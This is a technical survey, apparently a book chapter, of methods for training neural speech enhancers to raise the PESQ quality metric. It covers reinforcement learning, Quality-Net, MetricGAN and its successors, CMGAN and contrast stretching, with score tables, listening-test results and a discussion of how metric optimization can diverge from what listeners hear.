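Because PESQ has no usable gradient, researchers before 2019 either used reinforcement learning or rewrote parts of PESQ in differentiable form. In 2019 a group in Taiwan trained a second network to predict PESQ scores and used that network as the loss. Their first version froze the predictor and worked only briefly. The next version, MetricGAN, kept retraining the predictor.

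### Reinforcement learning

*DNN-based source enhancement self-optimized by reinforcement learning using sound quality measurements* (Koizumi, Niwa and colleagues, 2017) applied a training method used in game-playing programs. A Go program trained with reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat the moves it made in games it won. In this paper, the network's move was to choose a mask from 32 ready-made templates, and its reward was a perceptual score such as PEASS, which rates separated audio. In listening tests, the sound improved during training and ended up better than a conventional method's.

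The team's follow-up, *DNN-based Source Enhancement to Increase Objective Sound Quality Assessment Score*, dropped the templates and used PESQ as the reward. For every cell of the spectrogram, the network outputs a mask value and a variance, which together define a bell curve of possible outputs. The training program draws 20 slightly different enhanced versions of an utterance from these curves, computes the PESQ of each and subtracts the average of the 20. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the above-average versions more probable and the others less so. Leaving out a factor for the length of the utterance, the update follows

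$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(Z_k-\bar Z\right)\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(\hat s_k\mid x)$$

Here $Z_k$ is the score of version $\hat s_k$, $\bar Z$ is the average score, and $p_\theta(\hat s_k\mid x)$ is the probability density that the network assigns to that version, given the noisy recording $x$. PESQ only multiplies a gradient, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. If the 20 versions average 2.30, a version that scores 2.35 gets a weight of +0.05 and one that scores 2.26 gets −0.04. If the average weren't subtracted, both would get large positive weights, and recordings with little noise would dominate the training because their scores are higher.

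The drawback is that this method needs many samples. A single score for a whole utterance is used to adjust tens of thousands of mask values, so the estimate is very noisy with few samples. Each update used 10 utterances and 200 PESQ calculations, and the 10,000 updates took two million calculations and about two days. The team also had to keep the samples close to the network's own output. Each cell had a 5 percent chance of receiving a sampled mask value, which could differ from the network's value by at most 0.05. Training started from a network already trained by maximum likelihood, which is closely related to minimizing squared error.

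The tests used Japanese speech with noise from airports, amusement parks, offices and party rooms. These are the average PESQ scores, with the template method retrained on PESQ, this time with 128 templates:

| Input level | Noisy speech | Maximum likelihood | Templates | Sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 1.27 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| 0 dB | 1.73 | 2.27 | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| 6 dB | 2.20 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.76 |
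| 12 dB | 2.64 | 2.98 | 3.01 | 3.08 |

PESQ rose by about 0.1 over the starting network at every level. Under most conditions the squared error did not fall, so the gain did not come just from reducing squared error further.

Sixteen people then gave P.835 ratings to 20 files per system, all with an input level of 6 decibels. They rated the PESQ-trained enhancer significantly higher than the starting network for speech, background and overall quality. The higher speech rating is a little surprising, because the spectrograms show that the PESQ-trained enhancer removed more noise even where this damaged the middle and high frequencies of the voice. The team suggests that listeners may have heard the noise left inside the speech as a fault of the speech. Like the team's word test, this test included no unprocessed recordings for comparison.

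### Rewriting PESQ

The alternative was to write a simplified PESQ by hand, using only operations that have gradients. Martín-Doñas, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Deep Learning Loss Function based on the Perceptual Evaluation*, did this in 2018 for the central part of PESQ, the comparison of loudness maps. Their loss adds two disturbance terms to the ordinary squared error of the log spectrum, averaged over $T$ frames:

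$$J=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\text{MSE}_t+\alpha\,D^{\text{sym}}_t+\beta\,D^{\text{asym}}_t\right)$$

The symmetric term measures audible differences between the enhanced and the clean loudness. It ignores any difference smaller than a quarter of the quieter of the two, and counts only the excess over that threshold when the difference is larger. If the clean loudness in a band is 4, the threshold is 1, so an enhanced loudness of 4.8 counts as no difference and an enhanced loudness of 6 counts as a difference of 1. The asymmetric term covers only added sound, and only in bands where the enhanced speech has at least about two and a half times the power of the clean speech. They set $\beta$ to $0.309\,\alpha$, the same ratio as between the two disturbances in PESQ's formula, and chose $\alpha=0.1$ by trying several values on a separate dataset.

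PESQ corrects for constant filtering, such as the tone of a telephone line, by adjusting the clean reference to match the processed speech. In a training loss, this would let the network's output alter its own target, so Martín-Doñas and colleagues applied the correction to the enhanced speech instead. They also kept the squared error in the loss because they expected the disturbance terms to give misleading gradients if used alone.

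The network trained on the new loss averaged a PESQ of 2.69 on English speech at telephone bandwidth, with noises absent from training. The same network trained on squared error averaged 2.55, and the noisy files averaged 2.28. The average signal-to-distortion ratio hardly changed, but at an input level of 20 decibels it fell from 12.9 to 11.2 decibels. In a listening test, 23 people compared pairs of enhanced recordings on a scale from −3 to 3 and, on average, preferred the new loss by slightly more than 1 point over a rival loss that weights errors by frequency.

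The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to understand the metric in detail, decide what to leave out and start again for the next metric. Torch-pesq is a later rewrite of the same kind. Success with one network also didn't fully carry over to another. When Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a stronger, recurrent network on the loss of Martín-Doñas and colleagues, its average PESQ was 2.48, compared with 2.47 for squared error, and its STOI fell from 0.852 to 0.805. The loss improved results a good deal in heavy noise but made them worse in light noise.

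### Quality-Net as a fixed loss

Fu, Liao and Tsao wanted gradients without having to know how PESQ works, so they used Quality-Net, a network that predicts PESQ from spectrograms. Their version takes both the processed speech and the clean reference, as PESQ does, whereas an earlier one needed only the processed speech. Four convolutional layers process the two spectrograms, and an averaging step reduces the result to 50 numbers, however long the recording is. A few more layers turn these numbers into one score.

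In the first of two training stages, Quality-Net learned to predict PESQ from examples with known scores. The examples came from 300 sentences of TIMIT, a standard collection of read American English, mixed with 10 types of noise at five levels, for 15,000 noisy recordings. The team also included recordings processed by an existing enhancer, so enhanced speech was not entirely new to Quality-Net.

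In the second stage they froze Quality-Net and attached it to the output of a new enhancer. The enhancer had already trained on squared error and now trained to bring the predicted score to its maximum, normalized to 1:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(1-Q\left(x_u\otimes G(x_u),\,y_u\right)\right)^2$$

Here $x_u$ and $y_u$ are the noisy and clean spectrograms of utterance $u$, $G(x_u)$ is the enhancer's mask, $\otimes$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, and $Q$ is Quality-Net. The formula does not include true PESQ scores, so the second stage of training does not use the metric it is meant to raise.

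True PESQ rose within the first few updates, at a point where more training on squared error no longer helped. With further training it began to fall, while Quality-Net's prediction kept rising. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Quality-Net had not been trained on the speech that the updated enhancer produced. They compare these outputs to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Here, gradient descent produced the alterations because they raised the predicted score.

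This is a clear example of surrogate error. Quality-Net may have been accurate on recordings like those it was trained on, but as the enhancer trained, its output became less like those recordings and shifted towards ones that Quality-Net overrated. The same would happen with almost any fixed predictor if training ran long enough.

A few updates were still enough for a useful result. On the TIMIT test set, average PESQ rose from 2.467 with squared-error training to 2.569 with Quality-Net, while STOI slipped from 0.852 to 0.848. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, PESQ rose from 2.529 to 2.713. Fifteen listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings and chose the Quality-Net version significantly more often than the squared-error version (p = 0.00027). A fixed predictor can therefore improve an enhancer if someone monitors the true score during training and stops before it falls.

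### How MetricGAN works

The obvious remedy is to keep training the predictor on the enhancer's current output. The same three researchers, joined by Shou-De Lin, built MetricGAN on this idea. They trained the two networks in turn, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN for speech enhancement, the discriminator learns to output 1 for clean speech and 0 for enhanced speech, while the generator, which is the enhancer, learns to produce speech that gets an output close to 1.

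The trouble with an ordinary discriminator is that its labels have no connection to quality. An excellent enhanced recording and a terrible one both get the label 0. It may separate them from clean speech by some trait that hardly affects PESQ, and then its gradient sends the generator after that trait. MetricGAN replaces the label 0 with the recording's true score:

$$\mathcal L_D=\mathbb E_{x,y}\left[\left(D(y,y)-1\right)^2+\left(D(G(x),y)-Q'(G(x),y)\right)^2\right]$$

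Here $x$ is the noisy speech, $y$ the clean speech, $G(x)$ the enhanced speech and $D$ the discriminator. $Q'$ is now the real metric, such as PESQ, rescaled so that the best score is 1. The first term trains the discriminator to output 1 when clean speech is compared with itself. The second trains it to predict the true score of the generator's current output. Training needs only the value of $Q'$, which the standard PESQ program supplies, so it doesn't matter that PESQ has no gradient. The discriminator takes the clean speech as its reference because PESQ does, whereas the discriminator of an ordinary enhancement GAN takes the noisy speech.

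The generator's loss is

$$\mathcal L_G=\mathbb E_{x}\left[\left(D(G(x),y)-s\right)^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the score that the researchers want, normally 1. (Earlier formulas used $s$ for the clean speech.) There is no squared error or other comparison with the clean spectrogram, as there is in most GANs for enhancement. All the information about what to change in each cell comes through the discriminator.

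Fu and colleagues remark that "evaluator" might be a better name than "discriminator". The two networks in an ordinary GAN are trained on opposing objectives, but in MetricGAN a perfect discriminator would be a differentiable copy of PESQ, which would help the generator.

In each round, the generator enhances some noisy recordings and the PESQ program scores the results. The discriminator trains on these scores while the generator stays fixed. Then the generator trains on the discriminator's gradient while the discriminator stays fixed. The discriminator only needs to be accurate for audio close to the generator's current output. Training it this way can weaken what it learned earlier, so the original MetricGAN program also reused a tenth of its stored earlier outputs, according to the 2021 MetricGAN+ paper by Fu and colleagues.

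### One round in numbers

Suppose the enhanced café recording has a true PESQ of 2.0. On the older PESQ scale, which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the normalized score is

$$Q'=\frac{2.0+0.5}{5}=0.5$$

The discriminator's output for this recording is 0.7, and the target $s$ is 1.

The discriminator trains first. Its squared error on this recording is $(0.7-0.5)^2=0.04$, and the derivative with respect to its output is $2\times(0.7-0.5)=0.4$. The derivative is positive, so gradient descent adjusts the discriminator's weights to lower the output, for example to 0.6.

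Now the generator trains. Its loss is $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$. With the uncorrected discriminator it would have been 0.09, so the loss has gone up although the audio is still the same. The derivative with respect to the discriminator's output is $2\times(0.6-1)=-0.8$, which means that the generator should push this output up. To find out how, the training program follows the gradient back through the discriminator to each cell of the spectrogram. Take a cell between two stripes of the woman's voice, with a noisy magnitude of 2, and suppose that the discriminator's output would rise by 0.001 for each unit of magnitude removed there. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mask value $m$ in that cell is

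$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_G}{\partial m}=2\,(0.6-1)\times(-0.001)\times 2=0.0016$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the mask value is positive, so gradient descent lowers that value and the cell gets a little quieter. Backpropagation does the same calculation for every other cell, then computes the gradients for the generator's weights.

The discriminator might score the generator's next version of the recording at 0.66 when its true PESQ is 2.1, or 0.52 after normalization. The next round then starts by training the discriminator to predict 0.52 for that version. A frozen predictor would get no new label, so its output could climb from 0.7 towards 1 whatever happened to the true score.

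In the last formula, the value 0.6 affects only the size of the step, as long as it is below the target. The direction depends on the slope, −0.001. The generator would still move in the right direction if the discriminator's outputs were all too high by the same amount, but not if its slopes were wrong, even with accurate outputs. The training labels are scores, so the discriminator has to infer the slopes from differences between recordings, which is one reason it needs recordings close to the current output.

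### Limits on both networks

Fu and colleagues also restricted how sharply the discriminator's output can change. They wanted to prevent a tiny alteration of the spectrogram from causing a large jump in the predicted score, since a generator would soon find such alterations. Their method is spectral normalization. Every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, and the largest singular value of the matrix, $\sigma(W)$, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. Spectral normalization divides the matrix by this factor:

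$$W_{\text{SN}}=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

After this division no layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs, and so the whole network can't either:

$$\left|D(u)-D(v)\right|\le\|u-v\|$$

In preliminary experiments, spectral normalization made the discriminator's training more stable, but it can't replace retraining. Quality-Net also used spectral normalization, and its predictions still rose while true PESQ fell. Even a small gradient in the wrong direction can lower true PESQ if the enhancer keeps following it.

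The generator is a two-layer recurrent network that reads the utterance forwards and backwards. For each frame, it outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 at each of 257 frequencies. The program raises any value below 0.05 to 0.05 before applying the mask, so no time-frequency cell can lose more than 95 percent of its magnitude, or 26 decibels. This floor is meant to prevent musical noise, the chirping that remains when an enhancer silences most cells and leaves a few isolated ones. Fu and colleagues took the idea from the Japanese reinforcement-learning team, which had used a higher floor of 0.158, limiting the reduction to 16 decibels.

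These restrictions probably affect how the speech sounds after training on PESQ. A generator that can only turn existing cells down, and never completely off, has few ways to produce strange audio, since it can't add sound at a frequency and moment where the noisy recording has none. The good results from listeners apply to PESQ training within these limits. An enhancer that generates its own spectrogram would be much less constrained.

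### Scores

Fu and colleagues first tested MetricGAN on TIMIT, with 100 sentences in engine, street and white noise and the crying of a baby, at five levels from −12 to 12 decibels. The generator's structure stayed the same and only the training changed:

| Training | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| absolute error of the mask (L1) | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| L1 and an ordinary GAN loss | 2.002 | 0.751 |
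| policy gradient on PESQ | 2.098 | 0.743 |
| MetricGAN on PESQ | 2.133 | 0.760 |
| MetricGAN on STOI | 2.025 | 0.768 |

MetricGAN trained on PESQ had the highest PESQ, 0.1 above the L1 baseline, and its STOI was also slightly higher. The policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, raised PESQ by 0.065 and lowered STOI. An ordinary GAN loss improved neither score, which suggests that the gain comes from the labels rather than the alternating training. MetricGAN trained on STOI raised STOI, and its PESQ was about the same as the L1 baseline's. On the validation set, MetricGAN also needed fewer updates than the L1 loss to reach a given score.

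The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive than it looks. The policy gradient in the table tries random changes to the network's weights, while Koizumi and colleagues sampled different outputs from fixed weights. Fu and colleagues found their version very sensitive to its settings and could not get it to raise STOI at all, but at 12 decibels it had a higher PESQ than MetricGAN, 2.995 to 2.967.

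A more telling comparison is with the frozen Quality-Net, which Fu and colleagues did not include in the table. The two experiments apparently used the same test recordings, since the scores for the noisy speech agree to three decimals at the four levels they share:

| Input level | Noisy speech | Frozen Quality-Net | MetricGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dB | 2.375 | 3.010 | 2.967 |
| 6 dB | 1.963 | 2.614 | 2.616 |
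| 0 dB | 1.589 | 2.171 | 2.200 |
| −6 dB | 1.242 | 1.671 | 1.711 |

Both methods average a PESQ of 2.37. On this test, retraining the predictor did not raise PESQ noticeably above what a frozen predictor reached in its few good updates. Retraining was more reliable, though, because MetricGAN needed no preliminary training on another loss and did not have to be stopped just before the true score began to fall.

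MetricGAN scored a PESQ of 2.86 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, compared with 1.97 for the noisy files and 2.62 for the best earlier GAN system that Fu and colleagues list. The frozen Quality-Net had reached 2.713 on the same dataset, but some of its gap to MetricGAN may come from differences in setup. A comparable recurrent network trained on squared error scored 2.53 in the Quality-Net experiments and 2.71 in later ones by the same group. The TIMIT scores are evidently on the older raw scale, so they can't be compared with these wideband scores.

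Fu and colleagues also report three composite scores, which are computed to predict listeners' ratings of speech distortion, background noise and overall quality. MetricGAN did better than the earlier systems on speech distortion (3.99) and overall quality (3.42). On background noise it scored 3.18, below the 3.33 of an enhancer trained with a loss based on sound classification. Fu and colleagues take these results as a sign that training on PESQ carries over to other metrics.

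In *Stable Training of DNN for Speech Enhancement based on Perceptually-Motivated Black-Box Cost*, Kawanaka, Koizumi and colleagues (2020) report that MetricGAN's training fluctuated in its early rounds, and they attribute this to errors in the discriminator's predicted scores. The discriminator was trained only on clean speech and the generator's current output, so it could score noisier speech above the current output and push the generator in the wrong direction. The researchers added the noisy recordings and their true PESQ scores to the discriminator's training and made several other changes to the procedure. PESQ then rose steadily in three runs with different random selections of data. Their final score was 2.93, up from 2.73 before the PESQ training.

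### Listening tests

Fifteen people took part in the MetricGAN listening tests, using headphones in a quiet room. They heard pairs of recordings in random order and picked the one with the better quality. There were three comparisons, each with 20 pairs drawn at random from the TIMIT test set:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| MetricGAN on PESQ against L1 | MetricGAN significantly preferred |
| MetricGAN on PESQ against L1 with an ordinary GAN loss | MetricGAN significantly preferred |
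| L1 with an ordinary GAN loss against L1 alone | no clear difference |

Listeners' judgments matched PESQ in all three cases. They heard an improvement where PESQ rose by 0.1, and the small loss from the ordinary GAN made no clear difference to them. This is decent evidence that training on PESQ can help, and it fits the earlier results from Koizumi's team and from Martín-Doñas and colleagues.

A preference test, however, shows only which of two recordings people like better, not whether either is good, because a listener who dislikes both still has to choose. The tests did not include the unprocessed noisy speech, which some listeners might have preferred. They also left out the policy gradient and the frozen Quality-Net.

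Kawanaka and colleagues tested their PESQ-trained enhancer on 20 recordings with heavy noise, with nine participants giving P.835 ratings. It scored significantly higher than two older systems for speech and overall quality, but did not beat one of them for background noise. It is unclear how much PESQ training contributed to this result, because the older systems differed from the enhancer in much more than the loss, and the test did not include the network as it was before PESQ training.

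### Aiming for a chosen score

The target $s$ can also be set below 1, which trains the generator to produce speech with a mediocre or bad score. Fu and colleagues used this to examine what each metric responds to. They added a penalty that kept the mask values near 0.5, so that the generator would change only what affected the score most. For a low STOI target, the generator removed the speech. For a low PESQ target, it mostly let the output get noisier, and at extremely low targets it also removed some of the speech. Low targets were easier to reach than high ones, because there are many more ways to make a recording bad than to make it clean.

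MetricGAN can also aim at several metrics at once, with one discriminator for each. In every round, the program works out how far each true score is from its target and picks the metric with the largest gap:

$$i=\arg\max_n\left|Q'_n(G(x),y)-s_n\right|$$

The generator then trains on discriminator $i$ alone, while all the discriminators keep training on their own metrics to stay up to date. Suppose the targets are 0.60 for normalized PESQ and 0.90 for STOI, and the current scores are 0.45 and 0.80. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the generator trains on the PESQ discriminator. If this raises PESQ to 0.54 and leaves STOI at 0.80, the gaps become 0.06 and 0.10, and the generator switches to the STOI discriminator.

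Comparing gaps in this way makes the choice depend on each metric's scale. A gap of 0.1 is half a point of PESQ, but in STOI it is larger than the improvement over noisy speech from any training loss in the TIMIT table. Fu and colleagues tried the algorithm with PESQ and STOI on the tenth of the validation set with the highest scores. The generator could reach various combinations of scores, but training had difficulty converging when the targets were too far apart, such as a very high STOI with a very low PESQ. The two metrics are correlated, and some pairs of scores may be impossible for any audio. The researchers did not test whether training for high scores on both metrics makes speech sound better than training for one.

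### The error that retraining leaves in place

In every round, MetricGAN measures surrogate error, the gap between the discriminator's predicted score and the actual metric score, and trains the discriminator to reduce it. Neither of its losses includes metric error, the gap between the metric score and listeners' judgments, because training involves no listeners.

Kawanaka and colleagues, who also worked on making the discriminator more accurate, similarly write that because no objective score correlates perfectly with sound quality, raising every available score is not the essential goal.

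A more accurate surrogate for PESQ can make it harder to notice when PESQ itself disagrees with listeners. Too much training against the frozen Quality-Net lowered the true PESQ, so anyone who computed PESQ on a validation set could see the drop and stop. If the discriminator is accurate, the true PESQ keeps rising even if the generator has started to raise it in ways that listeners dislike. Detecting this problem requires a held-out metric or a listening test.

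## MetricGAN+, CMGAN and rising PESQ scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND

Other systems soon passed MetricGAN's PESQ of 2.86 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and by 2024 the best scored above 3.5 on the same 824 test recordings. The increase came from better ways of training on PESQ, better networks, and a fixed adjustment to the spectrum that works without any network. The researchers who built these systems rarely asked listeners whether they could hear the difference, so most of the evidence on this comes from held-out metrics and one small listening test.

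### MetricGAN+

MetricGAN+ (Fu et al., 2021) still uses a small recurrent network as the generator and trains it only on the discriminator's predicted PESQ. It makes three changes to the training.

MetricGAN+ also trains the discriminator on the noisy recordings, as Kawanaka's team had done. This adds a third term to the discriminator's loss, $\left(D(x,y)-Q'(x,y)\right)^2$, so the discriminator also learns to predict the PESQ score of the unprocessed input $x$.

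MetricGAN+ also doubles the replay of past outputs. In each round, the program stores 100 enhanced recordings with their PESQ scores, and the discriminator trains again on a random fifth of everything in the store, up from a tenth in MetricGAN. After 200 rounds the store holds 20,000 recordings, so the discriminator trains on 4,000 old ones for every 100 new ones, which makes training slow. PESQ was 2.82 without replay, 3.02 with a tenth and 3.05 with a fifth, and a larger share brought no further gain. Fu and colleagues suspect that without replay the discriminator is accurate only for the generator's latest outputs, which makes its gradient a poorer guide to PESQ.

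The last change concerns the mask. MetricGAN used an ordinary sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps every mask value between 0 and 1. MetricGAN+ uses

$$m=\frac{\beta}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},\qquad \beta=1.2$$

where $z$ is the network's raw output for a cell and $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve. The network learns a separate $\alpha$ for each frequency. The upper limit is above 1 because noise sometimes cancels part of the speech. If the clean magnitude in a cell is 1.0 and noise of magnitude 0.3 arrives in exactly the opposite phase, the noisy magnitude is 0.7, and restoring the speech would take a mask value of 1.43. With the new function, the generator can amplify a cell by up to 20 percent.

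Fu and colleagues added the changes one after another. Each row includes all the rows above it, and the last two columns are composite scores:

| Training | PESQ | Background | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN | 2.86 | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| no normalization of the input spectrogram | 2.95 | 3.11 | 3.49 |
| noisy recordings for the discriminator | 3.02 | 3.23 | 3.57 |
| replay of a fifth instead of a tenth | 3.05 | 3.15 | 3.57 |
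| learnable sigmoid (MetricGAN+) | 3.15 | 3.16 | 3.64 |

Almost a third of the gain came from no longer normalizing the input, which is not one of the three main changes. The largest single gain, 0.10, came from the sigmoid. The background score fell slightly overall, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the mask's minimum of 0.05 leaves some noise behind.

The learned values of $\alpha$ are near 0.5 at most frequencies, which makes the curve almost a straight line. At high frequencies they are far above 1, so the mask there is nearly binary. Fu and colleagues guess that the training noises contain little energy at high frequencies or that the behaviour reflects some property of PESQ. They did not run a listening test on MetricGAN+.

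### Deliberately mediocre speech

Close, Hain and Goetze (2022), in *MetricGAN+/-*, looked for another way to widen the range of examples on which the discriminator trains. They added a second generator, the "de-generator", which has the same structure as the enhancer but aims for a mediocre score $w$:

$$\mathcal L_N=\mathbb E_{x,y}\left[\left(D(N(x),y)-w\right)^2\right]$$

Here $N(x)$ is the de-generator's output. The discriminator trains on the true PESQ of this output as well as on the enhanced, noisy and clean speech. Close and colleagues chose values of $w$ that correspond to scores that are rare in the training recordings.

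With $w=0.5$ on the normalized scale, the enhancer's PESQ was 3.22, compared with 3.05 for MetricGAN+ when the same researchers retrained it with the public code. Most of this gain seems to come from giving the discriminator more examples of any kind, rather than mediocre ones in particular. In two control experiments, PESQ was 3.20 with $w=1$, which gives both generators the same goal of perfect speech, and 3.17 for ordinary MetricGAN+ with its replay share doubled again, to 0.4. STOI fell from 0.930 to 0.913 in the best version, slightly below the score of the noisy speech.

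Close and colleagues also tested the enhancers on real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, using a headset microphone as the clean reference. PESQ rose from 1.37 to 1.54 with MetricGAN+ and to 1.76 with the de-generator. The composite score for speech distortion worsened, falling from 2.96 to 2.67 with MetricGAN+ and to 2.86 with the de-generator. In spectrograms from VoiceBank-DEMAND, both enhancers left energy near 400 hertz throughout an utterance, more prominently with the de-generator. Close and colleagues suspect that the discriminator had not learned to penalize errors there, which would make the artifact a case of surrogate error.

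### CMGAN

In MetricGAN+ nothing but the predicted PESQ ties the output to the clean recording. Cao, Abdulatif and Yang (2022), in *CMGAN*, kept the discriminator but made it one of several losses. Abdulatif, Cao and Yang (2022), in *CMGAN*, a longer paper on the same system, give the weights:

$$\mathcal L_G=\mathcal L_{\text{TF}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\mathcal L_{\text{time}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{TF}}$ is a squared error on the spectrogram, with a weight of 0.7 on the magnitudes and 0.3 on the real and imaginary parts. $\mathcal L_{\text{time}}$ is the absolute error of the waveform. $\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}$ is MetricGAN's generator loss. The researchers chose the weights of the three losses, including the small weight of 0.01, to give them equal importance.

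The generator is also more capable. It combines attention, which relates distant parts of a recording to one another, with convolutions for local detail. One branch outputs a mask, and another outputs real and imaginary values that the program adds to the masked spectrogram, so the generator can correct the phase and add sound where the noisy recording has none. If PESQ were the only loss, the generator could produce strange audio in many more ways, but the other two losses penalize any large departure from the clean speech.

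CMGAN reached a PESQ of 3.41. Its creators retrained it with parts of the loss removed or replaced, and also measured the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio over short stretches of the recording:

| Training | PESQ | Segmental ratio |
|---|---|---|
| all three losses | 3.41 | 11.10 dB |
| without the discriminator | 3.24 | 10.56 dB |
| ordinary discriminator instead of PESQ | 3.28 | 10.75 dB |
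| without the waveform loss | 3.45 | 9.71 dB |

Training CMGAN on PESQ raised its PESQ score by 0.17 points and slightly raised the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is not part of the loss. Removing the waveform loss raised PESQ a little more but lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.4 decibels. The network and the other losses contributed more to the PESQ score than the discriminator did. Without any PESQ training, CMGAN scored 3.24, higher than MetricGAN+ and half a point higher than the recurrent network that Fu and colleagues trained on squared error.

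The composite scores rose too, but they are not held-out metrics. Abdulatif and colleagues explain that these scores are calculated partly from PESQ, so training on PESQ raises them even if nothing else improves. The same applies to the composite scores for MetricGAN and MetricGAN+.

The "Subjective evaluation" section of the long paper used no listeners. Abdulatif and colleagues instead used DNSMOS, which is at least a held-out metric, to score five enhancers on four datasets. CMGAN had the highest overall score on all four and MetricGAN+ the lowest. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, MetricGAN+ had a segmental signal-to-noise ratio below 1 dB, compared with 1.68 dB for the noisy speech. By that measure, it made the recordings worse, and Abdulatif and colleagues suggest that its discriminator raised PESQ to the detriment of everything else.

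### Perceptual contrast stretching

Chao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Contrast Stretching on Target Feature for Speech Enhancement*, raised PESQ without using it in a loss. They adapted gamma correction, which photographers and screen makers use to adjust the contrast of images, and applied it to the spectrogram. For a cell of magnitude $M$, the stretched magnitude $Y$ is

$$\log(1+Y)=\gamma\,\log(1+M),\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=(1+M)^{\gamma}-1$$

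The exponent $\gamma$ depends on how much a frequency band contributes to understanding speech. It is 1.4 from 400 to 4,400 hertz, falls to 1 below 100 hertz, and is about 1.08 near 8,000 hertz. In the middle band, stretching turns two cells with magnitudes of 10 and 0.1 into about 27.7 and 0.14, which widens the difference between them from 40 to 46 decibels. The program then normalizes the volume of the whole recording. The harmonics of the voice stand out more from the gaps between them, and the middle frequencies become louder relative to the bass and treble.

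Chao and colleagues used the method in two ways. They trained enhancers to output stretched speech instead of the original clean speech, and they also stretched recordings after enhancement. In the following table the first two rows use the second method and the others use the first:

| Recording or enhancer | PESQ before | PESQ with stretching |
|---|---|---|
| noisy speech, no enhancer | 1.97 | 2.47 |
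| Wiener filter (a classical method) | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| transformer for live audio | 2.76 | 3.07 |
| MetricGAN+ | 3.15 | 3.21 |
| DPT-FSNet, retrained | 3.11 | 3.35 |

In the first row, applying a fixed curve to unenhanced noisy speech raised PESQ by 0.50 and left STOI at 0.92. That PESQ gain is larger than the 0.44 by which MetricGAN+ leads its squared-error baseline.

Some of this gain may be audible, because noise that is weaker than the speech becomes even weaker relative to it. The curve also changes the tone of the voice, which listeners may or may not like. Chao and colleagues reported no listening test. They chose the exponent of 1.4 by trying values from 0.5 to 2.0 and keeping the one with the best scores, so the method is itself a small optimization against the metrics. Because it uses no surrogate, any part of the gain that listeners wouldn't hear comes entirely from error in the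 metrics themselves.

MetricGAN+ gained only 0.06 from stretching, possibly because a generator trained on PESQ already learns a similar emphasis. Later researchers have used stretching with other networks. *Exploiting Consistency-Preserving Loss and Perceptual Contrast Stretching to Boost SSL-based Speech Enhancement* (2024) applies it to both the noisy input and the clean target before enhancement.

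### The record after CMGAN

MP-SENet (2023) and SEMamba (2024) kept CMGAN's combination of a PESQ discriminator with other losses and mainly changed the network. In *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024) measured a PESQ of 3.56 for the published version of SEMamba and 3.70 for one of their own models, which has torch-pesq in its loss. A table in *Teacher-Free Self-Distilled Consistency Trajectory Learning for Fast Speech Enhancement* (2026) suggests that PESQ training still makes a large difference. A model with PESQ in its loss scores 3.55 and a model that learned from it scores 3.57, while the other enhancers score between 2.86 and 3.01.

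Small differences between these PESQ scores mean little. The original paper on DPT-FSNet reported 3.33, but Chao and colleagues got 3.11 when they retrained the model with slightly different settings. For MetricGAN+, three groups have reported 3.15, 3.13 and 3.05.

VoiceBank-DEMAND's test recordings come from only two speakers, and many are very short. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that PESQ requires at least 3.2 seconds of active speech. POLQA, which has a similar minimum, could score only 57 percent of the noisy test files. The same researchers raised the PESQ of the noisy files to 3.46 by adding one loud click to each, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

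VoiceBank-DEMAND is still in use, and *HC-AINet* (October 2026) calls it the primary benchmark. Competitions offer an alternative, since their organizers can score every system on the same new recordings. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) cites PESQ and DNSMOS, newer measures such as SCOREQ and SpeechBERTScore, and URGENT-PK, a model designed to rank competing enhancers in line with human perception. Using many metrics makes it harder to win by exploiting one of them, but organizers still need listeners to confirm that the winner sounds better.

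### What ten listeners heard

The clearest listening evidence on MetricGAN+ comes from *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (Richter, Welker and colleagues, 2022), in which a Hamburg group built a different kind of enhancer, SGMSE+. It adds random noise to the noisy spectrogram, then removes both the added and the original noise in 30 small steps. It learns what clean speech is like and generates a plausible example that fits the recording. Its loss does not include PESQ, but the researchers used PESQ scores on 20 validation recordings to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

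They compared it with MetricGAN+ and with Conv-TasNet, a network trained on SI-SDR. All three trained on read newspaper sentences mixed with recorded noise, and the test used the same kind of material:

| Enhancer | Trained on | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | | 2.01 | 2.64 | 13.5 dB | 3.34 |
| MetricGAN+ | PESQ | 3.03 | 3.52 | 10.5 dB | 3.67 |
| Conv-TasNet | SI-SDR | 2.99 | 3.65 | 19.9 dB | 3.79 |
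| SGMSE+ | no metric | 2.96 | 3.73 | 18.3 dB | 3.99 |

MetricGAN+ has the highest PESQ of the three enhancers but the lowest POLQA, SI-SDR and DNSMOS. Conv-TasNet likewise does best on the metric it was trained to optimize.

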